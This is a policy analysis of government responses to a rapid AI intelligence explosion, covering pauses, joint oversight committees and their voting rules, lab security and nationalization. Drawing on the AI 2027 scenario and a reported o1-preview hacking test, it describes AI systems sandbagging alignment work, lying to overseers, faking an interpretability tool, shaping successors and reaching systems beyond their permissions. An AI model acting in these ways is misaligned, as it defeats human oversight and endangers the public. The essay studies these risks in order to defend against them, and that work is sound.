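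Kaplan wants to combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. That seems right for deciding whether a lab may restart. The research speedup is closest to what a government would fear in an intelligence explosion, but it is the slowest to measure. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, could serve as an early alarm after a restart if the inspectors chose the test text and kept it secret. It would be little use for enforcing the pause, because counting the chips in use is simpler.

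### Whether a short pause is worth it

The best argument for a short pause is that the government can't catch up with a fast-moving lab without one. With the research stopped, a second team could finish its check, experts could examine the newest model for misalignment, and the president could brief congressional leaders and contact Beijing and allied governments before the facts changed again.

A president may still refuse to order a pause. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that after OpenAI's second pause, Donald Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and was far ahead of China. Even a voluntary pause is expensive, and OpenAI said that pausing came at great cost and delayed its research.

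How much of its lead the lab would lose by pausing depends on how fast its rival is moving. A rival with a multiplier of 2 would make 28 days of algorithmic progress during a 14-day pause, and the paused lab could do as much in about three days once it was back at a multiplier of 10. If the rival also had a multiplier of 10, it would make 20 weeks of progress during the pause, and the objection would be much more serious.

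Critics can also fairly object that nobody knows what would justify ending a pause. If the condition is proof that the model is safe, a two-week order could be renewed indefinitely. Fixed dates and the option of resuming from an earlier model reduce that risk, but they also mean the pause may end before anyone knows whether the model is safe. Officials should accept this when they sign the order.

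Factories would also keep making chips during the pause, so the lab could restart with more than it had before. If a lab's stock of chips triples every year, it grows by about 4 percent in two weeks, which hardly matters, but by about 73 percent in six months. Untested ideas would pile up too, because researchers would keep thinking. A long pause could therefore end in a burst of progress faster than the one it interrupted. To prevent this, inspectors could let the lab restart on a tenth of its research chips and add more every few days as long as the monitoring kept working. OpenAI took a similar approach in August, when it tested its safeguards on smaller training runs before going ahead with its largest.

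## Setting up a joint oversight committee

After a pause order expires, someone has to decide every few days how many chips the lab gets back and what its newest model may do. On a joint oversight committee, government officials and lab executives would make those decisions together. A president could set one up to manage the end of a pause, or as a milder alternative to a pause for a lab still running at full speed.

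The Oversight Committee in AI 2027 is the most detailed fictional example. In October 2027, after a leak about OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, the White House worries that the model is misaligned, that the company has become too powerful and that AI is taking people's jobs. The White House amends a 2026 defense contract to create the committee, which includes several government employees and the company's leaders. It also considers replacing the chief executive, but backs off when OpenBrain's employees protest.

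### Legal form and members

If the lab is willing, a contract is the quickest way to create a committee. The lab would promise not to take certain steps, such as starting a large training run, without the committee's approval. In the AI 2027 scenario, the fictional lab OpenBrain signs such a contract to stay on good terms with the president. A real lab might sign because it would rather have some votes on a committee than no say over a pause order. If the lab later broke its promise, a lawsuit would take too long to stop it, so the president should keep a draft pause order ready to sign.

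*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a firmer legal basis for oversight in a more extreme case, in which the US government has already centralized the development of human-level AI in a single project under its control. Congress would give a board of technical experts who can assess AI risk themselves binding authority to approve or reject the project's main decisions, especially on training new models and expanding what a system may do. Hastings-Woodhouse bases the proposal on interviews with experts and takes no position on whether centralizing would be wise.

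Congress has already created one committee on the future of AI, but that committee has no such authority. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) describes a body under the defense secretary that assesses where AI is heading and what adversaries are doing. The law applies mainly to the government, not to companies. It requires the committee to meet quarterly, but at an AI research multiplier of 50, a lab would make more than 12 years of algorithmic progress between meetings.

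A workable committee of ten might have five officials, three lab executives and two independent researchers with no shares in any AI company. The executives know what the lab can do and would have to carry out the decisions. The researchers could challenge them on technical points. The officials might not vote together. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes an administration split between people who have encouraged some oversight, such as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and people wary of slowing the labs down, such as the president's adviser David Sacks.

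### Information and agenda

The committee can act only on the information it receives. Hastings-Woodhouse wants technical teams to report at regular intervals, whenever a model shows any ability on a specified list, and whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grows by a set factor. In their own safety frameworks, OpenAI has used a factor of two, Anthropic four and Google DeepMind six.

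The effective compute trigger suits an intelligence explosion because it requires more frequent reports as research speeds up. If effective compute normally doubled every three months, a lab progressing at 5.5 times its normal rate would have to report about every 17 days. The committee could also meet more often as progress accelerates. If it met monthly at twice the normal rate, weekly at 10 times and daily at 50 times, roughly two months' worth of normal algorithmic progress would occur between meetings.

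Some warnings will be too urgent to wait for a committee meeting. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) proposes that labs rapidly tell their home governments about any potentially catastrophic risk that emerges from AI-accelerated research, and that they be able to detect internal agents that start training runs without permission. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a US government system for sending critical intelligence to the president and other top officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

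The same proposal includes a channel for technical staff who disagree with their managers about safety. A representative would argue their case so that they could stay anonymous, and someone would have to resolve the dispute, not just record it. Staff could also trigger an emergency pause. These are good ideas because the committee would otherwise hear mainly from executives.

The committee's agenda should be short:

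- whether the lab may keep using its newest model
- whether it may start a large training run
- which new permissions its AI systems may have
- what share of its chips may go to AI-run research

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that the board set red lines on the authority of AI systems that do research, with closer oversight as those systems speed up the research. A committee might, for example, forbid any AI system to approve changes to its own monitoring or to choose the goals of its successor. Before each new stage of development, the project would also have to present a safety case, a structured argument that going ahead is safe, so the burden of proof would fall on the people who want to continue.

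### How the voting rule decides the outcome

In both endings of AI 2027, the committee splits 6 to 4 over Agent-4. The majority votes to keep using it in one ending and to slow down and reassess in the other. Two members switching sides would reverse the result, and a different voting rule could reverse it even if no one switched.

The table assumes ten members and no abstentions. "Stop" means the lab puts the newest model in storage and goes back to an earlier one.

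| Votes to continue | Simple majority | Seven votes needed to continue | Seven votes needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Continue | Continue | Continue |
| 6 | Continue | Stop | Continue |
| 5 | Tie, so the default applies | Stop | Continue |
| 4 | Stop | Stop | Continue |
| 3 | Stop | Stop | Stop |

On a ten-member committee, a seven-vote threshold favors caution only if it applies to continuing. A 6 to 4 vote to continue would then fail, though it would pass under a simple majority. If the threshold applies to slowing or stopping instead, a 6 to 4 vote to do so fails and the lab carries on. Whenever four, five or six members want to continue, neither side has seven votes and the default applies. The people who draft the contract therefore decide the closest votes in advance when they choose that default.

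Requiring seven votes to continue also makes the committee more likely to stop a safe model. Suppose ten members vote independently, each with an 80 percent chance of voting to continue if the model is safe and a 50 percent chance if it is misaligned, because the evidence is unclear. If six votes are enough to continue, the committee lets a misaligned model continue 38 percent of the time and stops a safe one 3 percent of the time. Requiring seven votes lowers the first figure to 17 percent and raises the second to 12 percent. This is worthwhile if a mistaken stop delays work by a few days and a mistaken decision to continue is irreversible. In practice, members would hear the same briefings and influence one another, so the higher threshold would help less.

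Making the lab stop by default also gives it a reason to cooperate. If permission to use the newest model lapsed every week unless seven members renewed it, the lab would want to present good evidence on time. It would benefit from delays if permission instead continued until the committee revoked it.

The main objection is that any four members could hold up the lab for bad reasons, such as a grudge or a wish to help a competitor. Passing the decision to the president after 14 days of deadlock would reduce this problem.

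### What follows the vote in AI 2027

The committee hears worrying but indirect evidence. Adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some alignment tasks, almost as if the noise were disrupting a deliberate effort to do those tasks badly. Probes, tools for reading a model's internal activity, suggest that copies are thinking about deception and AI takeover even when their work gives them no reason to. But the probes also produce false alarms.

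When the committee votes to continue, OpenBrain makes a few quick fixes and the warning signs go away. But Agent-4 is still misaligned, and it designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests. The committee is delighted with Agent-5 and gives it more autonomy. China, three months behind, offers large concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause AI development, but the president turns them down. By 2030, a later AI system that shares Agent-4's goals kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

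When the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain at first leaves Agent-4 on but locks the shared memory that its copies use to communicate. The company also brings in several dozen outside researchers, which gives it about five times as much expertise in alignment. They question the copies separately and catch them telling contradictory lies, which persuades OpenBrain's leaders to shut Agent-4 down. Its replacement is easier to monitor but speeds up research only 20 times, compared with 70 for Agent-4, and China catches up. In response, the president uses the Defense Production Act to close the AI projects of five other American companies and move most of their computing power to OpenBrain.

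A useful lesson from these endings is that slowing down gave researchers time to collect better evidence. The committee had only suspicions when it voted, and the proof came from tests that researchers ran afterward. The endings don't show that a real committee should always vote to stop. AI 2027 does treat slowing down as the better choice, but it makes Agent-4 misaligned in both endings, so continuing was bound to be a mistake. A real committee might be dealing with a safe model.

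### The line to the president and Congress

In the slowdown ending, the president joins the committee. A real president should probably stay off it, because officials who owe their jobs to the president would rarely vote the other way with their boss in the room. A president with one seat could therefore control five votes.

The president would still need a way to act quickly. The committee's charter could let the president stop the lab at any time, but require a written order to overrule the committee if it refused to let the lab continue. The president's reasons and any dissenting opinions would go within 24 hours to the Gang of Eight, the congressional leaders who receive the most sensitive intelligence briefings. They could not veto the decision, but a president might hesitate to overrule the experts knowing that leaders of both parties would read the reasons. Only a statute could make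 this reporting duty firm, because a president could ignore a promise in a contract or get the lab to agree to change it.

### The September 2026 accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, names them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The one-page document contains four controls, which The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* sets out:

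- an outside auditor assesses whether the company's AI controls and monitoring work as intended
- an independent committee of the company's board oversees the auditors and the teams that run the controls, and receives their reports
- internal controls monitor what models can do, and whether they are aligned, during training and use
- an internal team checks that those controls are working

None of this gives the government joint authority over a lab. No official sits on the board committee, and the reports go to the company's directors. *Trump's ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) objects that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026) points out that the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", states no consequences for a company that ignores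 it. The four controls also don't limit the speed of AI-run research, so a lab could follow all four and still have an intelligence explosion.

Curi reports that Scott Kupor, who co-chairs the White House task force on AI, and other administration officials believe outside audits and reports to company boards have serious consequences under securities law, comparable to those of government oversight. Directors who hid an alarming audit from investors could face lawsuits. But securities law protects investors from being misled, so a company could fully disclose a danger and still press ahead. Any lawsuits would also come long after the deciding vote.

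The accord could still be useful in a crisis because it calls for auditors who already know the lab's systems, and a joint committee would need them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the accord but called it only "a start". Its mention of future laws is vague enough to allow for something stronger.

On the day of the signing, Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that five days later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force", to be led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. The task force adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days to finish. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that it commissioned a study of AI risk whose topics include control of models and accountability for them. The task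 force will consult the labs and make recommendations to the president, a much weaker role than deciding with executives each week what a lab may do.

### Capture by the lab or the White House

Putting officials on a committee doesn't guarantee independent judgment. AI 2027 notes that the defense officials and OpenBrain executives who decide what to do about Agent-4 would all lose a lot of power if they slowed the research down. The officials also depend on the company for most of what they know.

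In the scenario, the chief executive pretends to be neutral and offers extra safety training and monitoring as a compromise, so he doesn't have to argue that the model is safe. Suppose four members want to stop, three want to change nothing and three are unsure. The compromise passes 6 to 4, because the unsure members can support it without believing that the model is safe, and those who wanted no change will accept it since research continues at almost full speed.

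The committee could guard against this by first voting on whether the evidence shows that the model is safe, and only then discussing what to do. Its own technical staff should also draft the options. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that a risk monitoring team, separate from the people who manage the risks, estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint. Members could still vote to continue after hearing an estimate of 10 percent, but they would do so knowing the risk.

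The White House could also capture the committee's staff. By November 2026 the Commerce Department's AI testing body, CAISI, had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (PBS News, 2026) that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. An informal line lets political advisers soften a finding before anyone else reads it, though the president's need for technical advice may justify closer contact. Staff should send each finding in writing to all ten members at the same time and copy the congressional leaders.

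### Evidence that officials cannot follow

An official with no technical training can't judge whether a noise test or a probe is reliable, and will probably side with whichever expert seems more confident. The government has few experts of its own, and its testing center has no permanent leader and no longer publishes its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

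The committee could agree on what each result would mean before a test is run. For example, members might decide that the model goes into storage if probes flag deception in more than a set share of routine tasks. They could debate the right figure before anyone knew whom it would favor. Experts would still have to design the test, but they could no longer explain away a bad result.

Members should also ask for evidence they can assess without technical expertise, since few officials could follow a dispute about a model's internal activity. For example, anyone can see when two isolated copies of a model give incompatible accounts of the same work. Consistent accounts would prove little, though, because a capable model might have prepared them in advance.

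### Advice from the model under review

Like the team that checks the original claim, the committee may be tempted to rely on the lab's own AI. In AI 2027, after the committee votes to continue, the lab's AI, Agent-5, makes sure that no evidence appears that would make the committee stop. It builds a fake tool for reading models' thoughts. The tool gives correct results in every test case but falsely reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless, and the people who suspect a trick sound like conspiracy theorists.

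The committee should bar the suspect model, and any model it helped to train, from preparing evidence, analyzing the tests or advising members. Members would have to accept slower and less polished briefings.

This remedy weakens as the gap between human and AI abilities grows. In the slowdown ending, although the committee has done most things right, by April 2028 the AI systems are still writing most of the safety case for their own successor. The human researchers know they might be missing something, but they go ahead because China is close behind. A committee that wants to keep its judgment has to slow the research before that point, because afterward none of its members can tell good advice from bad.

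### A committee that keeps the power

If the committee succeeds and the lab builds a superintelligence that obeys the committee, its members would control the most powerful technology in the world, and most of them would not have been elected. In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, the enlarged committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, and some of them fantasize about taking over the world. An executive could secretly train the AI to be loyal to one person and to pass that loyalty on to its successors. A president could seek the same control openly by claiming the right to command the AI.

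The committee adopts several rules to prevent this. The full committee must approve any change to the document that sets the AI's goals, and the committee's formal orders outrank any individual's. The AI should not help with unapproved attempts to change the goals of future systems. All members, with their staff and AI assistants, can read the logs of everyone's conversations with the most advanced models, so no member can secretly use the models to plot against the others.

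These rules protect committee members from one another, but they don't protect the public. In the scenario, the committee must decide how much its AI may help each side in the 2028 presidential election. It gives both major parties the same access, partly out of idealism and partly because members might otherwise blow the whistle. The opposition candidate argues that Congress, not an unelected committee, should control the AI. The vice president answers that Congress would be too slow.

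That answer is fair for weekly decisions about chips and training runs, but Congress can set limits without making those decisions. It could end the committee's authority after 60 days unless both houses renewed it, and give the opposition party's leaders a seat or access to the logs. The committee's powers should cover only the lab's research. It should have no right to use the newest model for political advice, military planning or anything else unrelated to checking the model.

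Other safeguards would have to be built into the AI systems. AI 2027 suggests training them to follow the law, testing whether military systems would help with a coup, and sharing powerful abilities widely enough that no faction has much better ones than the rest. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a centralized project to plan in advance how it would respond to an internal power grab. Such a plan would be little use if only the suspects could carry it out, so people outside the project should hold some of the authority to switch the system off.

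Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) describes a later proposal from the AI 2027 team that would rely less on any one committee. Under an international deal, several companies in several countries would develop AI slowly, over perhaps a decade. This would make it harder for one small group to take over, but governments would have more labs to watch, and they could not negotiate such a deal in the first week of a crisis.

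## Taking over the lab's security

A pause order or an oversight committee can control a model only while nobody outside the lab has a copy. A security takeover would put officials in charge of the lab's guards, networks and staff access, while the company kept directing the research. If the lab agreed, new contract terms would be enough to start the takeover. In the scenario AI 2027, the president adds security requirements to OpenBrain's defense contract, but Chinese spies steal the model's weights before the changes can help.

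A government that takes over the lab's security would have to deal with three threats. A rival state might steal the weights or the research behind them. An employee or executive might misuse legitimate access, for example by selling secrets or using the newest model for private ends. And the AI system might act outside its permissions. Most security measures are meant to keep valuable things from leaving the building, so they work best against theft.

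### How secure the labs are now

Security experts commonly use a five-level scale from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and ordinary insiders. Level 4 should stop most operations by the leading state hackers, and level 5 might stop even the few operations that are top priorities for the most capable states.

In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But in its own August risk report, Anthropic conceded that its safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders or state hackers using previously unknown software flaws, and added that no other leading developer was secure enough either. CBS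 News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* describes how researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI. Stealing a company's model weights is harder than breaking into the company, but a state would have far more people and money than Hacktron.

The most alarming assessment comes from Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, often called the Gladstone report after their company. They interviewed more than 100 specialists and concluded that China had almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. A former OpenAI researcher told them that two flaws, which went unfixed for months, would together have let someone copy the company's most valuable weights undetected.

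Readers can't check the report's main claim, because its sources are anonymous and many details are redacted. The report also dates from April 2025, and labs have since taken spying more seriously. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA. Still, the December assessments support the same conclusion, so officials should plan as if a rival already has someone inside the lab.

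### The first days

Officials should secure the newest model's weights first. They could find every copy, put the spares in encrypted storage and keep the working copies at one guarded site. They could also replace all passwords and access keys, and require two people to approve any access to the weights. They would need the lab's engineers for this, and one of them might be a spy, so each engineer should work alongside someone from the government.

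The data center needs protection from sabotage as well as theft. Former special forces operators told Harris and Harris that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could disable a $2 billion data center for at least six months. If that happened, the lab would have to stop work or move its weights somewhere less secure. Simple additions to the site could block the cheapest versions of the attack.

The next step is to cut network connections. In AI 2027, thieves use an employee's credentials to get into about 25 servers and copy roughly 4 percent of a 3-terabyte model from each. At just under a gigabyte per second, copying each piece out takes about two minutes. If a physical device limited all outgoing data to one megabyte per second, the same theft would take 35 days, leaving far more time to detect it.

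Such a limit would be awkward for a model with millions of users, but an internal model has no outside users. Keeping the model internal also protects it from distillation. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory, describes how Chinese companies sent American models millions of requests and trained their own models on the answers. Guarding the weights doesn't prevent this once a model is on sale.

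Researchers would lose remote access and many of the online tools they rely on. The disruption seems tolerable for a few weeks, since OpenAI restarted its training in October 2026 without internet access.

### Guarding ideas and vetting staff

Ideas are harder to guard than weights, because a limit on outgoing data would not stop someone from explaining an idea in conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) identifies 44 ways an adversary could get a lab's research findings. The experts consulted for the paper worried most about people, including employees who give secrets away in casual conversation. Lab researchers told Harris and Harris that a single idea could make training ten times more efficient and take only ten minutes to explain.

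The main remedy is to divide the research into compartments, so that each person learns only what their work requires. A government could close shared documents and restrict access to each project's code within weeks. It would also have to limit what the lab's AI assistants can read, because an assistant with access to all the code may reveal one team's secrets to another. At the highest level of security, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add travel restrictions, a ban on remote work and housing on site. The experts they consulted broadly agreed that such measures would be very costly, but did not agree on whether the extra security was worth it.

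An intelligence explosion would make compartments easier to set up. If AI systems did most of the research, the lab could keep new findings from nearly all its staff. But fewer people would then be able to notice that something was wrong.

Vetting staff takes longer. In AI 2027, the government gives everyone who works on OpenBrain's models two months to get a security clearance. Most employees get one in time, but some foreigners and people with suspect political views lose their jobs or their access. At an AI research multiplier of 10, the lab would make 20 months' worth of normal algorithmic progress in that time. The government could move faster by suspending everyone's access to the weights and first vetting the few dozen people who most need it. Harris and Harris recommend private background checks, since the ordinary process for top secret clearances is slow and ignores much public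 information.

Vetting will miss some spies. One who is not a Chinese national remains at OpenBrain after the clearances. The government catches the spy in August by wiretapping employees, but by then China has the design of one new model and the plans for the next.

In the United States, wiretaps normally require a court order, although in an emergency the attorney general can authorize some surveillance of suspected foreign agents for up to seven days before getting one. Tapping an entire workforce without individual suspicion would be very hard to defend in court. Investigators could start with a less intrusive method, such as giving each suspect a slightly different version of a document and seeing which version leaks.

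### What would take months or years

An emergency takeover could not bring a lab to level 5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for that level, developed with lab security staff. It is meant to protect against an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The lab would run on a network with no outside connections, and the weights would be kept in even more isolated enclaves that run only approved code. The lab would also need shielded buildings and chips with security features that current chips lack.

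Thiergart and colleagues want labs to spend years preparing, until 2028 or 2029, so that they can then switch to level 5 within six months of deciding to. An expert told Harris and Harris that even level 4 would take 18 months to two years. Teams studying whether an existing data center could be upgraded to level 5 had tentatively concluded that it could not, and RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes new, purpose-built facilities. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* calls for a national effort to reach that level.

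A government with only weeks could perhaps get a lab to a solid level 3 and add some level 4 measures. That would make theft slower and easier to detect, but it would not reliably keep out a determined state.

| Measure | Time needed | Theft by a rival state | Misuse by an insider | AI acting outside its permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the weights to one site, with two people approving access | Days | Leaves fewer copies to attack | Stops most people acting alone | Little effect on copies already running |
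| Cutting network connections | Days | Closes most remote routes | Makes secrets harder to send out | Makes escape harder, but not sabotage |
| Dividing research into compartments | Weeks | Limits what one spy learns | Limits what one person can reach | Little effect if the AI works on every project |
| Vetting and counterintelligence | Weeks to months | Finds some spies | Finds some risky staff | None |
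| Building new secure data centers | Years | Best available protection | Stronger physical controls | Better containment |
| Restricting and monitoring the AI's own actions | Days to start | Some help if spies use the AI | Some help if insiders use the AI | Main defense |

### An AI system that is already inside

An AI system doing research has to work inside the secure area, with access to code and chips. Cutting network connections can keep it from copying itself elsewhere, which matters because OpenAI's agents had reached the internet in July. But a misaligned model could still hide flaws in the lab's code, spoil safety tests or shape its successor, all of which would look like normal work to the guards.

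Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned AI as a distinct kind of insider threat and expect defenses against spies to cover much of it. This is plausible for preventing the AI's escape, but much less plausible for preventing sabotage. Their first draft contains no measures specific to misaligned AI.

Harris and Harris describe an early case from a hacking test of OpenAI's o1-preview model. When the program it was supposed to break into failed to start, the model scanned the test network, found a control system that the testers had left exposed, and used it to start a new copy of the program that printed the answer. Background checks on the staff would not have prevented this, but tighter limits on what the model could reach would have.

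Fear of theft can make this threat worse. In AI 2027, OpenBrain puts the misaligned Agent-4 in charge of its computer security partly because the danger from Chinese spies is so great.

A government should take the newest model off all security work on the first day. Each task should come with only the permissions it needs, and those should expire when the task ends. People should approve any change to the monitoring or training code, and another company's model should check the logs. Requiring human approval would slow the research considerably, because people would have to read changes that the AI now makes by itself.

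### What secrecy would cost

A senior researcher told Harris and Harris that well over half of the researchers at leading labs were born abroad. Many are probably US citizens now and could get clearances, but a strict rule would still remove many skilled researchers, as the June 2026 ban on foreign nationals threatened to do. In AI 2027, the losses hardly slow OpenBrain because AI does most of the work. A government should worry more about losing people who can check that work.

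According to Harris and Harris, China pressures researchers through relatives at home, and it targets some American citizens of Chinese descent as well as Chinese nationals. But restricting what each person can access would be better than excluding people by nationality, which would have missed OpenBrain's last spy. Harris and Harris also suggest expanding a program that lets US national laboratories give foreign scientists limited access.

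Whistleblowers would face greater risks, since leaking from a classified project can be a crime. OpenBrain's oversight committee exists only because someone leaked a memo after the clearances and wiretaps were in place. If security had prevented the leak, the public and most of Congress might never have heard of Agent-4. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests protecting staff who reasonably believe that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely, a looser test than the "substantial and specific danger" in current law. Staff would also need a way to report concerns to someone independent of the officials running security, such as a congressional committee.

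Outside safety reviewers would need clearances too, so the government should vet a few dozen of them in the first group, alongside the engineers who handle the weights. The reviewers might be unable to publish what they find, but the government could let them publish their conclusions without technical details that would help a thief. Someone other than the lab or its security chief should decide what to remove, because both might want to hide embarrassing findings.

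Finally, a rival may see soldiers at a data center and researchers who have stopped traveling, and conclude, perhaps correctly, that the lab has become a weapons program. Harris and Harris argue that defense alone will fail and that the United States should combine it with operations to disrupt Chinese AI projects. A government that only wants to protect the weights would make that clearer by using civilian guards and keeping the lab's security separate from any such operations.

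### Whether the weights are worth the trouble

Supporters of a takeover can reply that nothing else a government does will matter without security. Harris and Harris argue that the United States has no lead to lose until the labs are secure.

Stealing the model would not erase the lab's whole lead, because a thief also needs chips. In AI 2027, China has the stolen model running by August but still moves at only half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it lacks computing power. Stolen weights also go out of date. If AI were speeding up algorithmic progress tenfold, a lab that kept working would make ten months' worth of normal progress in the month after the theft.

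A pause removes that second protection. During the pause, a stolen copy remains as good as the lab's best model, and the thief can use it to do research. The case for security is therefore strongest when a government is about to order a pause, and officials should secure the weights first.

A single positive finding from the assessment team is enough to justify the measures for the first days. Mass clearances, dismissals and travel bans should wait until a second team has confirmed the finding, because they do more lasting damage.

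## Nationalizing the lab

A security takeover leaves the company in charge of its research. Officials may want to go further if they think no private owner should control what the lab is about to build, or if the executives defy a pause order. Nationalization would give the government ownership of the lab, full operating control, or both.

### From contracts to ownership

Soft nationalization has already begun in other industries. Bloomberg Government's *Creeping Control of Military Industry Unsettles Some Lawmakers* (2026) reports that the US government has become the largest shareholder of the chipmaker Intel and the rare-earth miner MP Materials. A stake like this gives officials influence but doesn't let them stop a training run.

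*A short history of US nationalization and what it means for AI* (TBPN Digest, 2026) describes a compelled contract, such as an order under the Defense Production Act, as control without equity. In a government-led consortium, officials coordinate several labs as one project and may merge them. A temporary seizure puts officials in command of a lab, while a purchase makes the government its permanent owner.

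| Form | Who owns the lab | Who directs the research | How soon it could start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft nationalization | Mostly private owners | The company, under growing government influence | Days for one contract, years for much control |
| Compelled contract | Private owners | The company, on work the government specifies | Days, unless a court blocks it |
| Government-led consortium | Any mix | Officials, across several labs | Probably months |
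| Temporary seizure | Private owners | Officials, for a limited time | Days, once a law allows it |
| Outright purchase | The government | Officials | Weeks to months |

Buying a lab's shares might not give a government control of its research. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock market listing, describes a single share that gives the co-founders 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. A trust holds another special class of shares and generally elects most of the board. If a government bought every share on the open market, the founders could still outvote it on most matters, and the trust would still generally choose most of the board. The government would have to win over the founders and the trust, or take their control rights by law.

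### What seizure meant in 1917 and 1944

In December 1917, with the United States at war and freight bound for eastern ports backed up, President Wilson used a 1916 law to take over most of the country's railways. Treasury Secretary William McAdoo ran them as one system. The companies kept ownership and most workers kept their jobs, but McAdoo replaced the company presidents with federal managers, many of them railway executives. In March 1918, Congress set the rent the government would pay each company at its average operating income over three earlier years. The government returned the railways in March 1920, nearly 16 months after the fighting ended, and lost more than $1 billion on the arrangement.

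The retailer Montgomery Ward was less cooperative. Its chairman, Sewell Avery, rejected a government order to extend a union contract, and in April 1944 soldiers carried him out of his Chicago office. The government returned the property within two weeks. Avery still wouldn't comply, and in December the Army seized company sites in several cities. A judge ruled the second seizure unlawful in January 1945, an appeals court disagreed in June, and the Army stayed until October.

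Removing Avery took a few minutes, but it didn't end the dispute. The railway takeover went more smoothly because it had a clear statute behind it and the people who ran the trains stayed. They knew the job, and it changed little from month to month. Officials who took over a lab would be responsible for research that changed every week, and they would depend even more on the people who understood it.

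### An emergency seizure, step by step

The first step would be an act of Congress, because no current statute clearly allows the seizure of a lab and, under the steel seizure case, the president can't seize one without a statute. In 2008 Congress needed about two weeks to pass a $700 billion rescue of the banks. At an AI research multiplier of 10, a lab would make about 20 weeks of algorithmic progress in that time, so the president would need a pause order to stop the research while Congress debated. A short bill could name the company, limit the seizure to 60 days, specify who commands the lab and guarantee compensation.

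Officials would then take custody of the model weights, using the same first-day measures as in a security takeover. Data centers are harder to take over because labs rent much of their computing power. The bill should therefore cover the lab's rights under its leases, and officials should serve orders on the cloud companies at the same hour. Customer service could continue under its existing managers. Handing the chips to another lab could take weeks, according to *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* by jhallard, an engineer who spent a few years at a leading lab.

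Keeping the staff would be the hardest step. The Thirteenth Amendment bans forced labor, and California generally doesn't enforce noncompete agreements. The company should remain the employer, since ordinary federal salaries are far lower. A purchase would turn employees' shares into cash, removing one reason to stay. The government could offer bonuses payable after 30 and 90 days, but jhallard points out that many core researchers are already worth tens of millions of dollars. They might care more about the purpose of the seizure and whether it had an end date.

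One official should run the lab under written limits on what it may do, and the existing research managers should report to that official. An oversight committee could approve the largest decisions. On the first day, the official should cancel the old executives' privileged access to the newest model, because they could otherwise keep using it after being removed from office.

Finally, the law should specify how the seizure ends. The lab could go back to its owners after 60 days unless Congress votes to extend the seizure or buy the company. But officials can't forget research methods they have learned, and competitors may have moved ahead by then. The law would also have to specify who owns any model that the lab trained under government command.

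### What the owners are owed

The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use "without just compensation". Courts usually award fair market value on the date of the taking, or what an informed buyer would pay a willing seller. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property, so a lab's weights and unpublished methods probably would too. Wong and Shroff's *What happens if America nationalizes AI* reports that legal experts see compensation as a significant hurdle. Compensation would not have to delay a lawful seizure, though, because owners can sue for more money afterward.

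Buying Anthropic at its market price would cost a government more than $1.5 trillion. The company went public on November 19, 2026, and its shares closed at $119.68 on December 3, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026). Reports of its value imply different share counts. 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026) valued the company at $1.57 trillion when the price was $118.855, which implies 13.2 billion shares. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) valued it at $1.75 trillion at $97.17, which implies 18 billion. One source may be counting stock options or classes of shares that the other leaves out.

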